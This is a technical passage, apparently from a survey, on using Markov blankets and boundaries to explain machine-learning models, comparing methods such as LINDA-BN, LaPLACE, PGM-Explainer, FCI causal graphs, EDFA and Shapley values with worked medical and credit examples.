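Suppose again that a nurse and a doctor each record whether the patient has a cough, in columns C and C2, and that they always agree. A model that follows the 0.45 rule could use either column or both. Its outputs on real patients would be the same whichever it used, so no amount of hospital data could reveal which. Both {C, A} and {C2, A} are boundaries of Ŷ.

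Altered records can settle the question. The table shows what four versions of the model output for a patient without an allergy when the two columns disagree:

| Version of the model | Nurse: cough, doctor: no cough | Nurse: no cough, doctor: cough |
|---|---|---|
| uses the nurse's column | disease | no disease |
| uses the doctor's column | no disease | disease |
| needs a cough in at least one column | disease | disease |
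| needs a cough in both columns | no disease | no disease |

Two test records are enough to distinguish the four versions. The difference matters if the hospital stops filling in the doctor's column to save money. If the software treats a blank as "no cough", the second and fourth versions will output "no disease" for every patient.

Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which a model outputs the average of two identical columns. Once one column is known, the other adds no information about the output, so either one would count as redundant in a conditional independence test. But the model relies on both columns, because raising either one from 0 to 2 while the other stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

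When the nurse and the doctor disagree about a few patients, the model's outputs on those patients' existing records may be enough to show which column it uses. A test that alters inputs doesn't require such patients. It is also much easier to run than an experiment on the disease, since it requires only a computer and access to the model.

Showing that a model never uses an input is harder. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 537 million pairs of records that differ only in the input being tested. One has to examine the model's formula or run a program that can prove facts about all possible records at once.

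### Observing a feature and changing an input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish between a feature of the real world and the corresponding input to the algorithm. The two normally have the same value, but one can change the input without changing the world. If T is the set of inputs to change and x_T their new values, the average output after the change is

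E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the other inputs, X_rest, keep their ordinary distribution. Calculating this average doesn't require knowing what causes what in the real world, because the inputs cause the output whatever the relationships among the features.

If one merely observes x_T, the other inputs take the values that usually accompany it. For the 0.45 rule and smoking, with half of all patients smoking, the results are:

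| Situation | Share of patients with the output "disease" |
|---|---|
| observing smokers | 24.8% |
| observing non-smokers | 13.6% |
| entering "smoker" in every record | 19.2% |
| entering "non-smoker" in every record | 19.2% |
| everybody had really smoked | 24.8% |
| nobody had ever smoked | 13.6% |

The two middle rows are equal because the rule doesn't rely on smoking. The last two differ because smoking causes disease, disease causes coughs, and the rule relies on coughs. Smoking therefore causes some of the outputs, even though the model never uses the smoking column. Changing a patient's smoking entry wouldn't change the output, but the patient might have got a different one by never smoking.

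### Inputs that never occur together

Changing one input at a time can create records that no real patient could have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute about this in research on importance scores. Janzing and colleagues recommend changing inputs in almost all cases. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on cases it would never receive, which can exaggerate the influence of strongly correlated features.

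*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) takes the second side. It argues that two models with the same outputs on all data that can occur should receive the same explanation. Its example has two inputs, one of which is always a fixed multiple of the other. Height in centimetres and inches works the same way. One model outputs the height in centimetres, and another outputs

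centimetres + 10 × (centimetres − 2.54 × inches)

The bracket is zero for every correctly recorded patient, so the two models agree on those patients. But if someone types one inch too many, the second model's output drops by 25.4 while the first model's stays the same.

The difference between these models matters in practice because the columns can disagree in real records, through typing errors, missing values or a change in procedure. Someone checking whether a model will keep working needs to know how it responds when they disagree, but someone who only wants to describe which patients receive which outputs doesn't. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two practical examples to argue similarly that neither approach is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

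An outsider without access to the model, such as someone refused a loan by a company that keeps its model secret, can't alter the model's inputs. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built *ExplainerPFN* for such cases. It estimates importance scores from the features and predictions alone. They don't claim to recover how the particular model works, because models with identical predictions can use their inputs differently. Their method estimates the average scores across the kinds of data and models in its training examples. An applicant would learn what such a model typically depends on, but the model that refused the loan might be an exception.

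### Explaining the output for one patient

Even the correct boundary of Ŷ describes the model as a whole and may explain little about its prediction for a particular patient. For example, allergy is in the boundary of the 0.45 rule's prediction, but for a patient without a cough, the rule outputs "no disease" with or without an allergy.

A sufficient reason describes one output. As *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines it, it is a set of features whose values for this case guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The reason is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives an equivalent definition from earlier work by Shih and colleagues, who call such a set a prime implicant explanation. For the 0.45 rule, the minimal sufficient reasons are:

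| Patient | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| cough, no allergy | disease | the cough and the lack of an allergy, together |
| cough, allergy | no disease | the allergy |
| no cough, no allergy | no disease | the lack of a cough |
| no cough, allergy | no disease | the lack of a cough, or the allergy |

Either feature alone is enough to produce the last patient's output, so the output would change only if both features changed.

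Sufficient reasons resemble Markov blankets in several ways. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that the full set of inputs is always sufficient. Adding inputs to a sufficient reason also leaves it sufficient. One can find a minimal reason by starting with all the inputs and removing them one at a time. After each removal, a program called a verifier checks whether any values of the removed inputs could change the output.

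A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a rule outputs "yes" if X₁ and X₂ are both "yes", or if X₃ is. When all three are "yes", {X₁, X₂} and {X₃} are both minimal reasons, but {X₃} is smaller.

A model relies on a feature if and only if the feature appears in a minimal sufficient reason for at least one possible case. If changing the feature alone can flip the output for some case, every sufficient reason for that case must include it. If the feature never affects the output, removing it from a sufficient reason leaves the reason sufficient, so no minimal reason includes it. When every combination of values can occur, the features that appear in at least one of these minimal reasons therefore form the Markov boundary of Ŷ.

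*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives a more detailed example. Susan is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A, and a decision tree outputs "yes" for her. Her age and blood type are one minimal sufficient reason, and her age and weight are another. Her weight therefore makes no difference to the output as long as her age and blood type stay the same.

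The example also lists necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of features that can flip the output if they change in the right way. Susan's age is one, and her weight and blood type together are another. Not every change to the second set would flip the output. If her blood type were B, for instance, the output would still be "yes" at any weight.

A sufficient reason guarantees the model's output for every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones. Limiting the guarantee to records that exist can make it meaningless. A unique admission number, for example, would then be a sufficient reason for any output of any model, just as the social security number determined every diagnosis in the FOCUS example. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* likewise describes tasks in which any feature is a sufficient explanation, whatever the classifier does.

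### Boundaries for one patient

Some researchers have fitted Markov blankets to individual cases. Visweswaran and Cooper (2010), in *Learning Instance-Specific Predictive Models*, describe an algorithm that looks for several blanket models suited to a particular patient and averages their predictions. They tested it on 21 datasets. Jabbari, Visweswaran and Cooper (2018), in *Instance-Specific Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, argue that treating a patient requires understanding the causal mechanisms in that patient, which may differ from those in the population.

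These methods concern the patient's real condition, Y, not the output of a model someone else has trained. The difference matters even for a single patient. Among smokers without a cough, the probability of disease is 0.087 for those without an allergy and 0.051 for those with one. A doctor estimating such a patient's risk would want to know about the allergy, but the lack of a cough is enough to determine the 0.45 rule's output.

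Facts about a particular patient can also make some features irrelevant to Y. In the earlier example with two coins and a switch, the ordinary boundary contains all three features, but a boundary for a case with the switch off needs only the switch.

### Models that output accurate probabilities

The boundary of Y does explain some models' outputs. If Y is binary and the model's output Ŷ is exactly P(Y=1 | X), then a feature affects the output if and only if it affects that probability, so Y and Ŷ have the same boundaries.

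A model that comes close to the true probabilities can't depend much on features outside the boundary for ordinary patients. Its expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible error by the average squared gap between its outputs and the true probabilities. Among smokers in the disease example, the lowest possible error is 0.124. If a model's error is 0.126, the average squared gap is 0.002, so its outputs are typically within about 0.045 of the true probabilities. A clinic visit doesn't change the true probability once the boundary features are known, so two common records that differ only in the visit must get similar outputs.

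This part of the inference is valid, but it has limits. The hospital usually doesn't know the lowest possible error, so it can't tell how close the model's error is to it. Rare records contribute little to the average error, and altered records that never occur contribute nothing, so the model can behave very differently on them.

A small dependence can also decide a yes/no output. The true probability of disease is 0.471 for non-smokers with a cough and no allergy. Suppose a model outputs 0.51 for those who went to the clinic and 0.46 for those who didn't. Both outputs are close to the true probability, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic visit alone determines which of these patients the model classifies as having the disease.

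### Bayesian network classifiers

A Bayesian network can classify by calculating P(Y | X) from its own probability tables. The factors that don't contain Y cancel, as they did for the disease, so the result depends only on the parents, children and spouses of Y in the network. Galwaduge and Samarabandu call this the "optimally MB aligned model", where MB stands for Markov blanket. They used it on only one of their seven datasets because learning a network for the others required too much computation.

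The explanation comes from the model's own network, which may differ from the true one. If the learning algorithm misses the arrow from allergy to cough, the classifier ignores allergy, even though it is in the target's true boundary.

A network can also have more arrows than it needs, such as the earlier one with an arrow from the clinic visit to the disease. The effects of the visit cancel out under the true probabilities, but they usually don't cancel exactly when the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of patients. The classifier then relies slightly on the visit.

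The cancellation also requires a complete record. If nobody recorded whether a patient has a cough, the network uses the clinic visit as evidence of one. For that patient, the visit affects the output even though it is outside the boundary.

### Models trained only on the boundary

Training a model on the boundary columns alone makes the aligned-model assumption true, because the model, whatever its type, then can't rely on any other column. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Galwaduge and Samarabandu's hospital readmission task, the method confined to the boundary used 10 features on average and the other methods used about 29, with comparable accuracy.

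The guarantee comes from removing the other columns, so it would also hold for three columns chosen at random. Choosing the Markov boundary ensures that the remaining columns contain all of the table's information about Y. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the model uses every column it receives. For example, the 0.45 rule could have come from a model trained on exactly S, C and A.

A feature excluded from a model can still affect its predictions through data preparation. Suppose the hospital fills in missing cough entries based on whether the patient went to the clinic. The clinic visit then affects the outputs for those patients, although the model has no column for it. Ruling this out requires examining every step between the original record and the output.

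## Methods that explain a prediction by a Markov blanket

Restricting a model to the Markov boundary is an option only before training. Several methods instead take a trained model and look for a Markov blanket of its output, Ŷ. Most create their own data by altering records and running the model on the altered versions. How they alter the records largely determines which blanket they can find.

### LINDA-BN

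Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, introduced LINDA-BN, which explains one prediction at a time. Its features all run from 0 to 1, and it works in five steps:

1. Make 300 copies of the record, moving each feature by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Sort the values of each feature into four groups.
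4. Learn a Bayesian network over the features and the output by hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time as long as the network's score improves.
5. Show the whole network if it has at most ten variables, and otherwise only the blanket of the output.

The blanket is therefore that of Ŷ, and it describes the model only near one record. A feature is excluded if shifts of 0.1 in its value have no effect, even if a larger change would flip the output.

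LINDA-BN also uses the network to judge whether the prediction is reliable. It distinguishes four patterns:

| Pattern | What the network shows | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | features point into the output, and nearly all copies get the same output as the original | the prediction is probably correct |
| Unreliable | no feature is connected to the output | the prediction is wrong |
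| Contrast | most copies get a different output from the original | the prediction may be wrong |
| Uncertainty | most copies get the same output as the original, but many don't | the prediction needs checking |

Moreira and colleagues tried this on two neural networks, one that predicts diabetes with 73.8% accuracy and one that predicts breast cancer with 98.4% accuracy. On the diabetes test set, the patterns were distributed like this:

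| Model's prediction | High confidence | Contrast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "diabetes", correct | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| "no diabetes", correct | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| "diabetes", wrong | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| "no diabetes", wrong | 86% | 0% | 14% |

The uncertainty pattern was more common among the errors, as intended. But 86% of the patients whose diabetes the model missed had the high-confidence pattern, a larger share than among the patients it correctly diagnosed. In this test, contrast was most common among correct diagnoses of diabetes, although Moreira and colleagues conclude that it mostly coincides with errors. The percentages for the errors are all multiples of one seventh, so there may have been only seven errors of each kind. On the breast cancer test set, every false alarm had the high-confidence pattern.

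High confidence means that small changes to the record rarely change the output. A model can be wrong about a whole group of similar patients, and its output for each will then be stable. The pattern also depends on the size of the shifts. When they reached half of each feature's range, almost 80% of the diabetes cases fell under uncertainty.

### What independent perturbation does to the graph

LINDA-BN changes each feature independently of the others. By d-separation, the output can then only be a common effect of the features, so it has no children or spouses in the graph. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence.

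Suppose the altered records and their outputs are faithful to some graph in which arrows join at least two features to Ŷ.

- The features are independent of each other, so no arrow joins two of them.
- Suppose an arrow ran from Ŷ to a feature X₁. Take any other feature X₂ that is joined to Ŷ. If its arrow runs into Ŷ, the path X₂ → Ŷ → X₁ is a chain. If it runs out of Ŷ, the path X₂ ← Ŷ → X₁ is a fork. Either way the path is open when nothing else is known, so X₁ and X₂ would be dependent. But they were drawn independently.
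- Every arrow must therefore point into Ŷ. A variable without children has no spouses, so the boundary of Ŷ consists of its parents alone.

If only one feature is joined to Ŷ, the data are consistent with an arrow in either direction. The Markov boundary is that one feature in both cases, and we know that the model computes its output from its input.

For example, the rule that outputs "disease" for everyone with a cough and no allergy does so more often for smokers (24.8%) than for non-smokers (13.6%) in real records. Drawing each feature independently, at its overall frequency, removes this association. About 33% of the drawn records have a cough and 80% have no allergy, so the rule outputs "disease" for 26% of them, whether or not they list the patient as a smoker. The output's only parents are the cough and the allergy.

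Drawing features independently makes every combination of the drawn values possible, so the Markov boundary of Ŷ is exactly the set of inputs that the model relies on, even when two columns are identical in the real records. However, some of the altered records may describe patients who could not exist, as *Shapley Flow* (2020) also notes.

The same property means that the graph can't show how the features are related in the real world. Allergies cause coughs, for example, but data in which the two are sampled separately won't reflect that. If a method reports a child or spouse of Ŷ from such data, the learning step must have produced it, either from a chance pattern in the sample or from a preference built into the score.

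LINDA-BN's score has such a preference. It is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

score = log-likelihood − (ln n ÷ 2) × number of probabilities in the network's tables

With 300 copies, each probability in a network's tables lowers the network's score by about 2.85 points. Suppose the model relies on three features, each sorted into four groups. The tables need 73 probabilities if the arrows run from the features to a yes-or-no output, but only 19 if they run from the output to the features. The first network is the correct one, and its larger tables put it 154 points behind. It usually fits the data better, but no set of features can improve the fit to 300 yes-or-no outputs by more than 300 × ln 2, or 208 points, so the network with the wrong arrows can easily score higher.

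Moreira and colleagues suggest that a network in which the output points to the features may indicate a record close to the model's decision boundary, where its output changes. That may often be right, since the network can have arrows to or from the output only if the output varies. But the share of copies with each output gives the same information without a network.

The formula creates a more serious problem for completely stable predictions. If all 300 copies get the same output, no feature can help predict it, so any arrow would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The best network therefore leaves the output unconnected, and LINDA-BN would classify the prediction as unreliable. A first arrow improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty only if at least 7 of the 300 copies get a different output, or more than 7 if those copies are spread across different groups of the feature's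 values.

Yet the paper reports no unconnected outputs with shifts of 0.1. In one of its breast cancer examples, six features point into an output with full confidence. Six features with four groups each would need 4,096 probabilities, which would add a penalty of about 11,700 points, so the published formula would never select that network. The program must have used a different score or handled such cases differently, which makes it hard to know what the arrows show about the model.

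### LaPLACE

*LaPLACE* (Minn, 2023) also alters the features and searches for the blanket of Ŷ, but it draws new values from each feature's distribution in the training data instead of making small shifts. The model labels 5,000 records made this way, and the search method IPC-MB then looks for the blanket. IPC-MB starts with every feature joined to the output and removes a feature whenever it finds a set of other features that makes that feature and the output independent, trying the smallest sets first. Finally, LaPLACE learns a Bayesian network over the members of the blanket.

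Minn compared it with two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of a record. SHAP scores features with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. Minn used each method to explain the predictions of a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on two datasets. One came from the Alarm network, and the other was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended.

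To score an explanation, Minn took only the features it listed, used them in a classifier and measured the F1 score on test data. Here F1 measures how well the classifier predicts the label. The averages over 100 explanations were:

| Dataset | Method | Features listed | Random forest | Bayesian network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | LIME | 5 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
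| Alarm | SHAP | 5 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| Alarm | LaPLACE | 5.79 on average | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 5 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 5 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| COMPAS | LaPLACE | 4.70 on average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Minn treats this score as a measure of how faithful an explanation is to the model. But the score measures how well the listed features predict the label, not whether the model relies on them. For the earlier rule that outputs "disease" for everyone with a cough and no allergy, the correct explanation lists the cough and the allergy, and the best classifier using those two features is correct for 86.4% of patients. Adding smoking makes the explanation wrong, because the rule doesn't use it, but raises the best possible accuracy to 86.8%. If the labels were the rule's own outputs, both lists would allow perfect prediction, so the score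 still wouldn't penalise the mistake.

An ordinary search for the boundary of the recorded outcome could do very well on this test without running the random forest. On Alarm, LaPLACE also had an advantage because it listed more features than its competitors. The perfect score on COMPAS is suspicious because nobody can predict reoffending without error. One of the columns probably recorded something that happened after the new offence.

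Minn also measured how much the 100 explanations agreed by pooling their features and calculating the entropy, which is low when the same few features keep appearing. On Alarm, the entropy was 2.72 for LaPLACE, 3.78 for LIME and 4.23 for SHAP. In bits, 2.72 is the entropy of about 6.6 equally common features. Since each LaPLACE explanation listed 5.79 features on average, the explanations must have shared nearly all their features.

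That result is good if the explanations were for the same case, but worrying if they were for different cases, because the features that matter can differ between patients. Minn doesn't specify how much of the original record the altered ones keep. If LaPLACE redraws every value from the training data, nothing in the 5,000 records depends on the patient, and the blanket describes the model as a whole.

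Minn hopes that LaPLACE can also uncover unfairness, for instance by showing race as a spouse of the prediction when its influence is indirect. But LaPLACE perturbs each feature independently, which prevents this. Suppose a model uses a person's neighbourhood but not race, and the two are related in the population. The relation disappears in the perturbed samples, so race doesn't belong to the blanket. An auditor would have to look for indirect influence in the original records.

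*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses a score that does test the model. The score is how often the classifier gives the same label to a random input and a second one that agrees with it on the listed features. Under the cough-and-allergy rule, two patients who agree on the cough and the allergy always get the same output, but two who agree on smoking and the cough get the same output only 84% of the time. Replacing the allergy with smoking in the list would therefore lower the score by 16 points, while the best possible accuracy on the recorded outcome would fall by only about one point, from 86.4% to 85.5%.

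### PGM-Explainer

A graph neural network can classify the nodes of a graph, such as traders who rate each other, or the graph as a whole. It does this by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) explains the network's predictions with a Bayesian network whose variables stand for nodes.

Their method picks nodes at random and replaces their features with the average over all nodes. It records which nodes it altered and whether the prediction changed significantly, and repeats this between 400 and 4,000 times, depending on the task. It then narrows down the nodes with pairwise tests and learns a Bayesian network over those that remain, using the BIC score.

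In a faithful distribution, the target's parents and children are always associated with it, and a spouse is always associated with the child it shares with the target. The set of all variables associated with the target, plus all variables associated with any of those, therefore contains the whole Markov boundary. The tests can find this set without conditioning on any variable.

Vu and Thai prove this, but their algorithm then keeps only a fixed number of variables, those most strongly associated with the target. A spouse can have no association with the target on its own, in which case it would be among the first variables dropped. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the final explanation contains the boundary.

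When the model classifies a whole network, the method alters each node independently, so the prediction can't have spouses and the problem doesn't arise. When the model instead classifies individual nodes, each variable records both whether the method altered that node and whether the model's prediction for it changed. Altering one node can change the predictions for several others, so the variables are no longer independent and the target can have real children and spouses.

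It also makes membership in the blanket harder to interpret. The variable for the target node records whether the method altered that node. If altering the target changes the prediction for a neighbour, the neighbour's variable is evidence about the target's variable, so the neighbour can enter the blanket even if its own features have no effect on the target's prediction.

Vu and Thai offer an option that forbids the target from having children, because they expect spouses to confuse non-experts. In their example, the blanket of a node C consists of a parent B, a child A and a spouse E. With the option on, all three become parents of C. The option changes the arrows but not the data or the members of the blanket, so the arrows can't show which node influences which inside the model.

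The experiments compared PGM-Explainer with a version of SHAP and with GNNExplainer, an earlier method for graph neural networks:

| Test | PGM-Explainer | SHAP | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial networks, accuracy of the nodes named | 0.88–0.97 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.61–0.95 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha traders, precision of the top three | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Bitcoin-OTC traders, precision of the top three | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

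In the artificial networks, a node's true label, Y, depends on its position in a small group. An explanation gets credit for naming the members of that group, so the score measures how well it finds what determines Y. Vu and Thai observed that the trained models could sometimes find the right label without using the whole group. For the traders, the score counts an account named in the explanation as a mistake if that account never rated the target or rated it negatively. But a negative rating might be why the model classified the target as untrustworthy.

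In a third test, ten people rated explanations for 48 correctly classified images of handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave much higher scores to PGM-Explainer than to SHAP or a method based on gradients. The raters couldn't see which parts of the image the model used, so they could judge only whether an explanation looked sensible.

### Causal graphs of the output

Altering inputs is less useful when they are pixels, because people want to know which features a model responds to, such as a bird's wings or its tail. Sani and colleagues, who ran the experiment with bars and circles described earlier, use images that people have annotated with such features. They learn a causal graph over the annotations and Ŷ from unaltered images, with the rule that Ŷ can't cause anything in the image.

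*Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) recommends causal methods partly because importance scores don't show which of two variables affects the other. When explaining a classifier's prediction, that direction is already known, and the difficulty is to separate features that influence the output from features that are only correlated with them. The Markov boundary of Ŷ alone can't do this, since it may contain a feature that is only a proxy for something nobody annotated.

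Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI, a search method that allows for hidden common causes. It begins with every pair of variables joined and removes an edge when a test finds the two independent given some set of the others. It then works out what the remaining edges can mean:

- The feature is a cause of the output.
- Something unrecorded affects both the feature and the output, and the feature itself is not a cause.
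- The feature may be a cause, or something unrecorded may affect both, or both may be true.

Because FCI needs only the images' annotations and the model's outputs, an auditor can use it on a model that a company keeps secret.

The known probabilities behind the simulated bars and circles make it possible to check FCI's graph, which pointed to vertical bars and an unrecorded feature. The best rule outputs "yes" when an image contains a vertical bar or a circle, and it is right 81.4% of the time. A rule that uses only one of these shapes, or neither, can do no better than output "yes" for every image, which is right 75% of the time. The network classified 81% of 2,000 new images correctly, so it must have relied on both vertical bars and circles, as the graph suggested.

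The other two studies used real images:

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Task | choose among 9 groups of species | pneumonia or not |
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Accuracy on new images | 86.6% | 74.6% |
| Annotated features | 26 | 7 |
| Most stable possible causes | wing shape, wing pattern | collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), infiltration, fluid (effusion) |

A feature is "stable" if it kept appearing as a cause or possible cause when Sani and colleagues repeated the search on random resamples of the data, 50 times for the birds and 100 for the X-rays. Tail shape was also fairly stable for the birds.

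Sani and colleagues find the X-ray result reassuring because all three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But they took the healthy comparison images from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every image with any of the seven findings came from a pneumonia patient. A network that recognised pneumonia by a different sign would still output "pneumonia" more often for images with these findings. FCI can allow for such an unrecorded sign, but the edges it found often did not show whether the finding or something unrecorded was responsible.

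Sani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true causes in the two real studies. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly advises treating graphs from independence tests as candidate hypotheses. One way to test them is to alter an image realistically, for example by adding fluid to a healthy lung, and see whether the output changes. Users of Google's image-labelling service did something similar in 2020, after it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun". When they crudely lightened the skin in the image, the label changed to "monocular".

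LIME and SHAP, applied to the same models, highlighted regions of each image. Highlighting a wing doesn't show whether its shape or its pattern affected the prediction, so LIME and SHAP explain a different aspect of the prediction than the Markov blanket method does.

### Choosing features for recourse

Unlike the other methods, Galwaduge and Samarabandu's method for recourse uses the boundary of Y. In their setting, a person who has been refused a loan supplies more facts until the lender can suggest a change that would reverse the decision. Supplying each fact places some burden on the person, such as the effort of finding an old document, and the method aims to reach useful advice while keeping that burden low.

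Their method, explanation-driven feature acquisition (EDFA), first estimates the boundary of Y from training data and groups each child with its spouses. It looks for the group that promises the most per unit of cost:

(number of spouses + 1) ÷ cost of the parent or child

In the disease example, with equal costs, the cough scores 2 because it has the allergy as a spouse, and smoking scores 1. The question about the cough therefore comes first and the one about the allergy next, an order that makes sense because of explaining away. After each answer, the method checks which of the collected features could flip the model's output.

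Galwaduge and Samarabandu compared EDFA with three existing methods, DIME, EDDI and GSMRL, which collect features to improve predictions:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Features | Estimated boundary | Collected by EDFA | Collected by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | credit risk | 20 | 2 | 2 | 15.1–15.9 |
| Adult Income | income above $50,000 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 7.6–8 |
| HELOC | repayment of home equity credit | 22 | 5 | 4 | 17.6–18 |
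| Taiwan Credit | default next month | 23 | 7 | 7 | 16.2–18 |
| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| GMSC | financial distress within two years | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6.3–7 |
| Diabetes 130 | return to hospital | 39 | 11 | 10 | 29–29.6 |

EDFA collects fewer features because it can't collect any from outside the estimated boundary. On German Credit it could collect at most two. The boundary estimated there may well be too small, since independence tests miss real members when data are scarce, and this dataset was too small for Galwaduge and Samarabandu to train their neural network.

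Following EDFA's advice also meant changing fewer features, for example 1.1 on German Credit compared with about 2.1 for the other methods. But the total size of the changes, measured as the distance from the person's original record, was smallest for EDFA in only three of the six datasets where it produced enough advice to measure.

The method depends on the "aligned model" assumption, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu did not test on a model trained on the full table. For XGBoost, they trained a separate model for each set of collected features. For their neural network, they used a mask to hide the features not yet collected. In both cases, EDFA's model could use only boundary features, so the assumption held by construction. They left the results of their one Bayesian network out of the paper.

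The other methods flipped the output by changing features outside the boundary, which is indirect evidence against the assumption. An easy direct test would be to train a model on the full table, change one feature outside the boundary at a time, and count how often the output flips.

The paper also offers a statistical guarantee for people who stop supplying facts early. With the settings in the experiments, the lender can be 95% confident that the decision and the advice would still hold after further questions for at least 80% of such people. The guarantee requires a separate set of past cases. By the simplest version of the calculation, about 150 cases are enough if their failure rate is 10%, and about 600 are needed if it is 15%. But EDFA stops asking once it has the whole boundary, so the guarantee seems to cover only further questions about boundary features. A lender whose model uses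 the full table would need to test the advice on complete records.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu suggest that restricting advice to the boundary makes the system harder to game, though they didn't measure this. The disease example gives a reason to doubt it, because the cough is in the boundary, and a patient who takes a cough suppressant would change the cough-and-allergy rule's output from "disease" to "no disease" while remaining just as ill.

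The same problem could make advice harmful. For one patient in the hospital data, EDFA's suggestion for changing the prediction was to take four fewer medications and raise the insulin dose. If the number of medications predicts a return to hospital because sicker patients need more of them, dropping four could make the patient worse. Galwaduge and Samarabandu assume for simplicity that people can act on every boundary feature they supply, and they leave accounting for the direction of the arrows to future work.

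## How boundary membership compares with feature importance scores

A Markov boundary is a set, so a feature is either in it or not. SHAP and most other popular explanation methods instead give every feature a score, and a feature outside the boundary can score higher than every feature in it.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to prediction, treat the features as the members and let v(M) measure how well one can predict with the feature set M. Suppose we learn the features one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes:

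φⱼ = the average over all orders of [v(M ∪ {j}) − v(M)]

where M contains the features that came before j. The values of all the features add up to the total improvement.

Take the smokers in the disease example, and suppose again that 95% of people with a cough go to the clinic, compared with 1% of people without one. Let v(M) be the reduction in the lowest possible squared error, which starts at 0.210:

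| Features known | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| allergy | 0 |
| clinic visit | 0.066 |
| cough, with or without the visit | 0.074 |
| clinic visit and allergy | 0.077 |
| cough and allergy, with or without the visit | 0.086 |

The Shapley values are 0.043 for the cough, 0.035 for the clinic visit and 0.008 for the allergy. The visit adds nothing in the three orders where the cough comes before it, but a lot in the other three. The allergy never adds more than about 0.012. It therefore scores less than a quarter as much as the visit, even though it is in the boundary and the visit isn't.

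### Outsiders with the highest scores

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example in which one outsider outscores every member. Think of A, B and C as three skills, and of T and S as a student's results in two exams (the letters have nothing to do with the disease example):

T = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

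The skills and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 4. The target is T, and its boundary is {A, B, C}. Once we know the skills, the only new information in S is the luck in the other exam, which is unrelated to T.

Ma and Tourani measure prediction by R², the share of the variation in T that a linear regression explains. They use a new regression for each set of features:

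| Features known | R² without S | R² with S |
|---|---|---|
| no skills | 0 | 0.563 |
| one skill | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| two skills | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| three skills | 0.750 | 0.750 |

S is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the four differences between the columns:

(0.563 + 0.333 + 0.125 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.255

The remaining 0.495 goes to the three skills, which get 0.165 each.

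Keeping the three highest-scoring features would select S and two skills, which give an R² of 0.625, compared with 0.750 for the boundary. If only one or two features can be kept, however, the best set includes S, because S alone explains more than any single skill and S with one skill explains more than two skills.

In Ma and Tourani's second example, a feature outside the Markov boundary has a higher Shapley value than all the boundary features combined. C is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. A records whether C is 3 or 4, and B records whether C is even. Each is correct 95% of the time. The target is usually 1 when A and B match and 0 when they differ, so {A, B} is the boundary. The best guess is right 50% of the time with no features, 52.5% with A or B alone, and 90% with both. With C alone it is right 82% of the time, because C nearly determines both A and B. The Shapley values are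 about 0.09 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.22 for C, although C adds nothing once A and B are known.

Both examples prove only that such rankings are possible. Ma and Tourani leave open how common they are in real data.

### What the average hides

The separate improvements contain more information about the graph than their average. Ma and Tourani prove three results for faithful distributions, using a measure of prediction that is highest only when the estimated probabilities are correct:

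- A parent or child of the target always improves the prediction, whatever else we know.
- Any other feature, including a spouse, adds nothing in at least one context.
- A feature with no path to the target never adds anything.

They also state that if one feature makes another redundant, but not the other way round, the first has the higher Shapley value. That is true of the cough and the clinic visit. But the proof requires the second feature to stay redundant when we learn further features, and a collider can prevent this. For example, the allergy is no evidence about the disease once we know about advertising, but it becomes evidence when we also learn about the cough. If advertising hardly affected smoking, its score would be close to zero and the allergy's would not, but the theorem as stated would still put advertising above the allergy.

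*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average improvement with the minimum. In the exam example, the minimum is 0.021 for each skill, which occurs when we already know only S, and zero for S itself. The minimum therefore recovers the boundary here.

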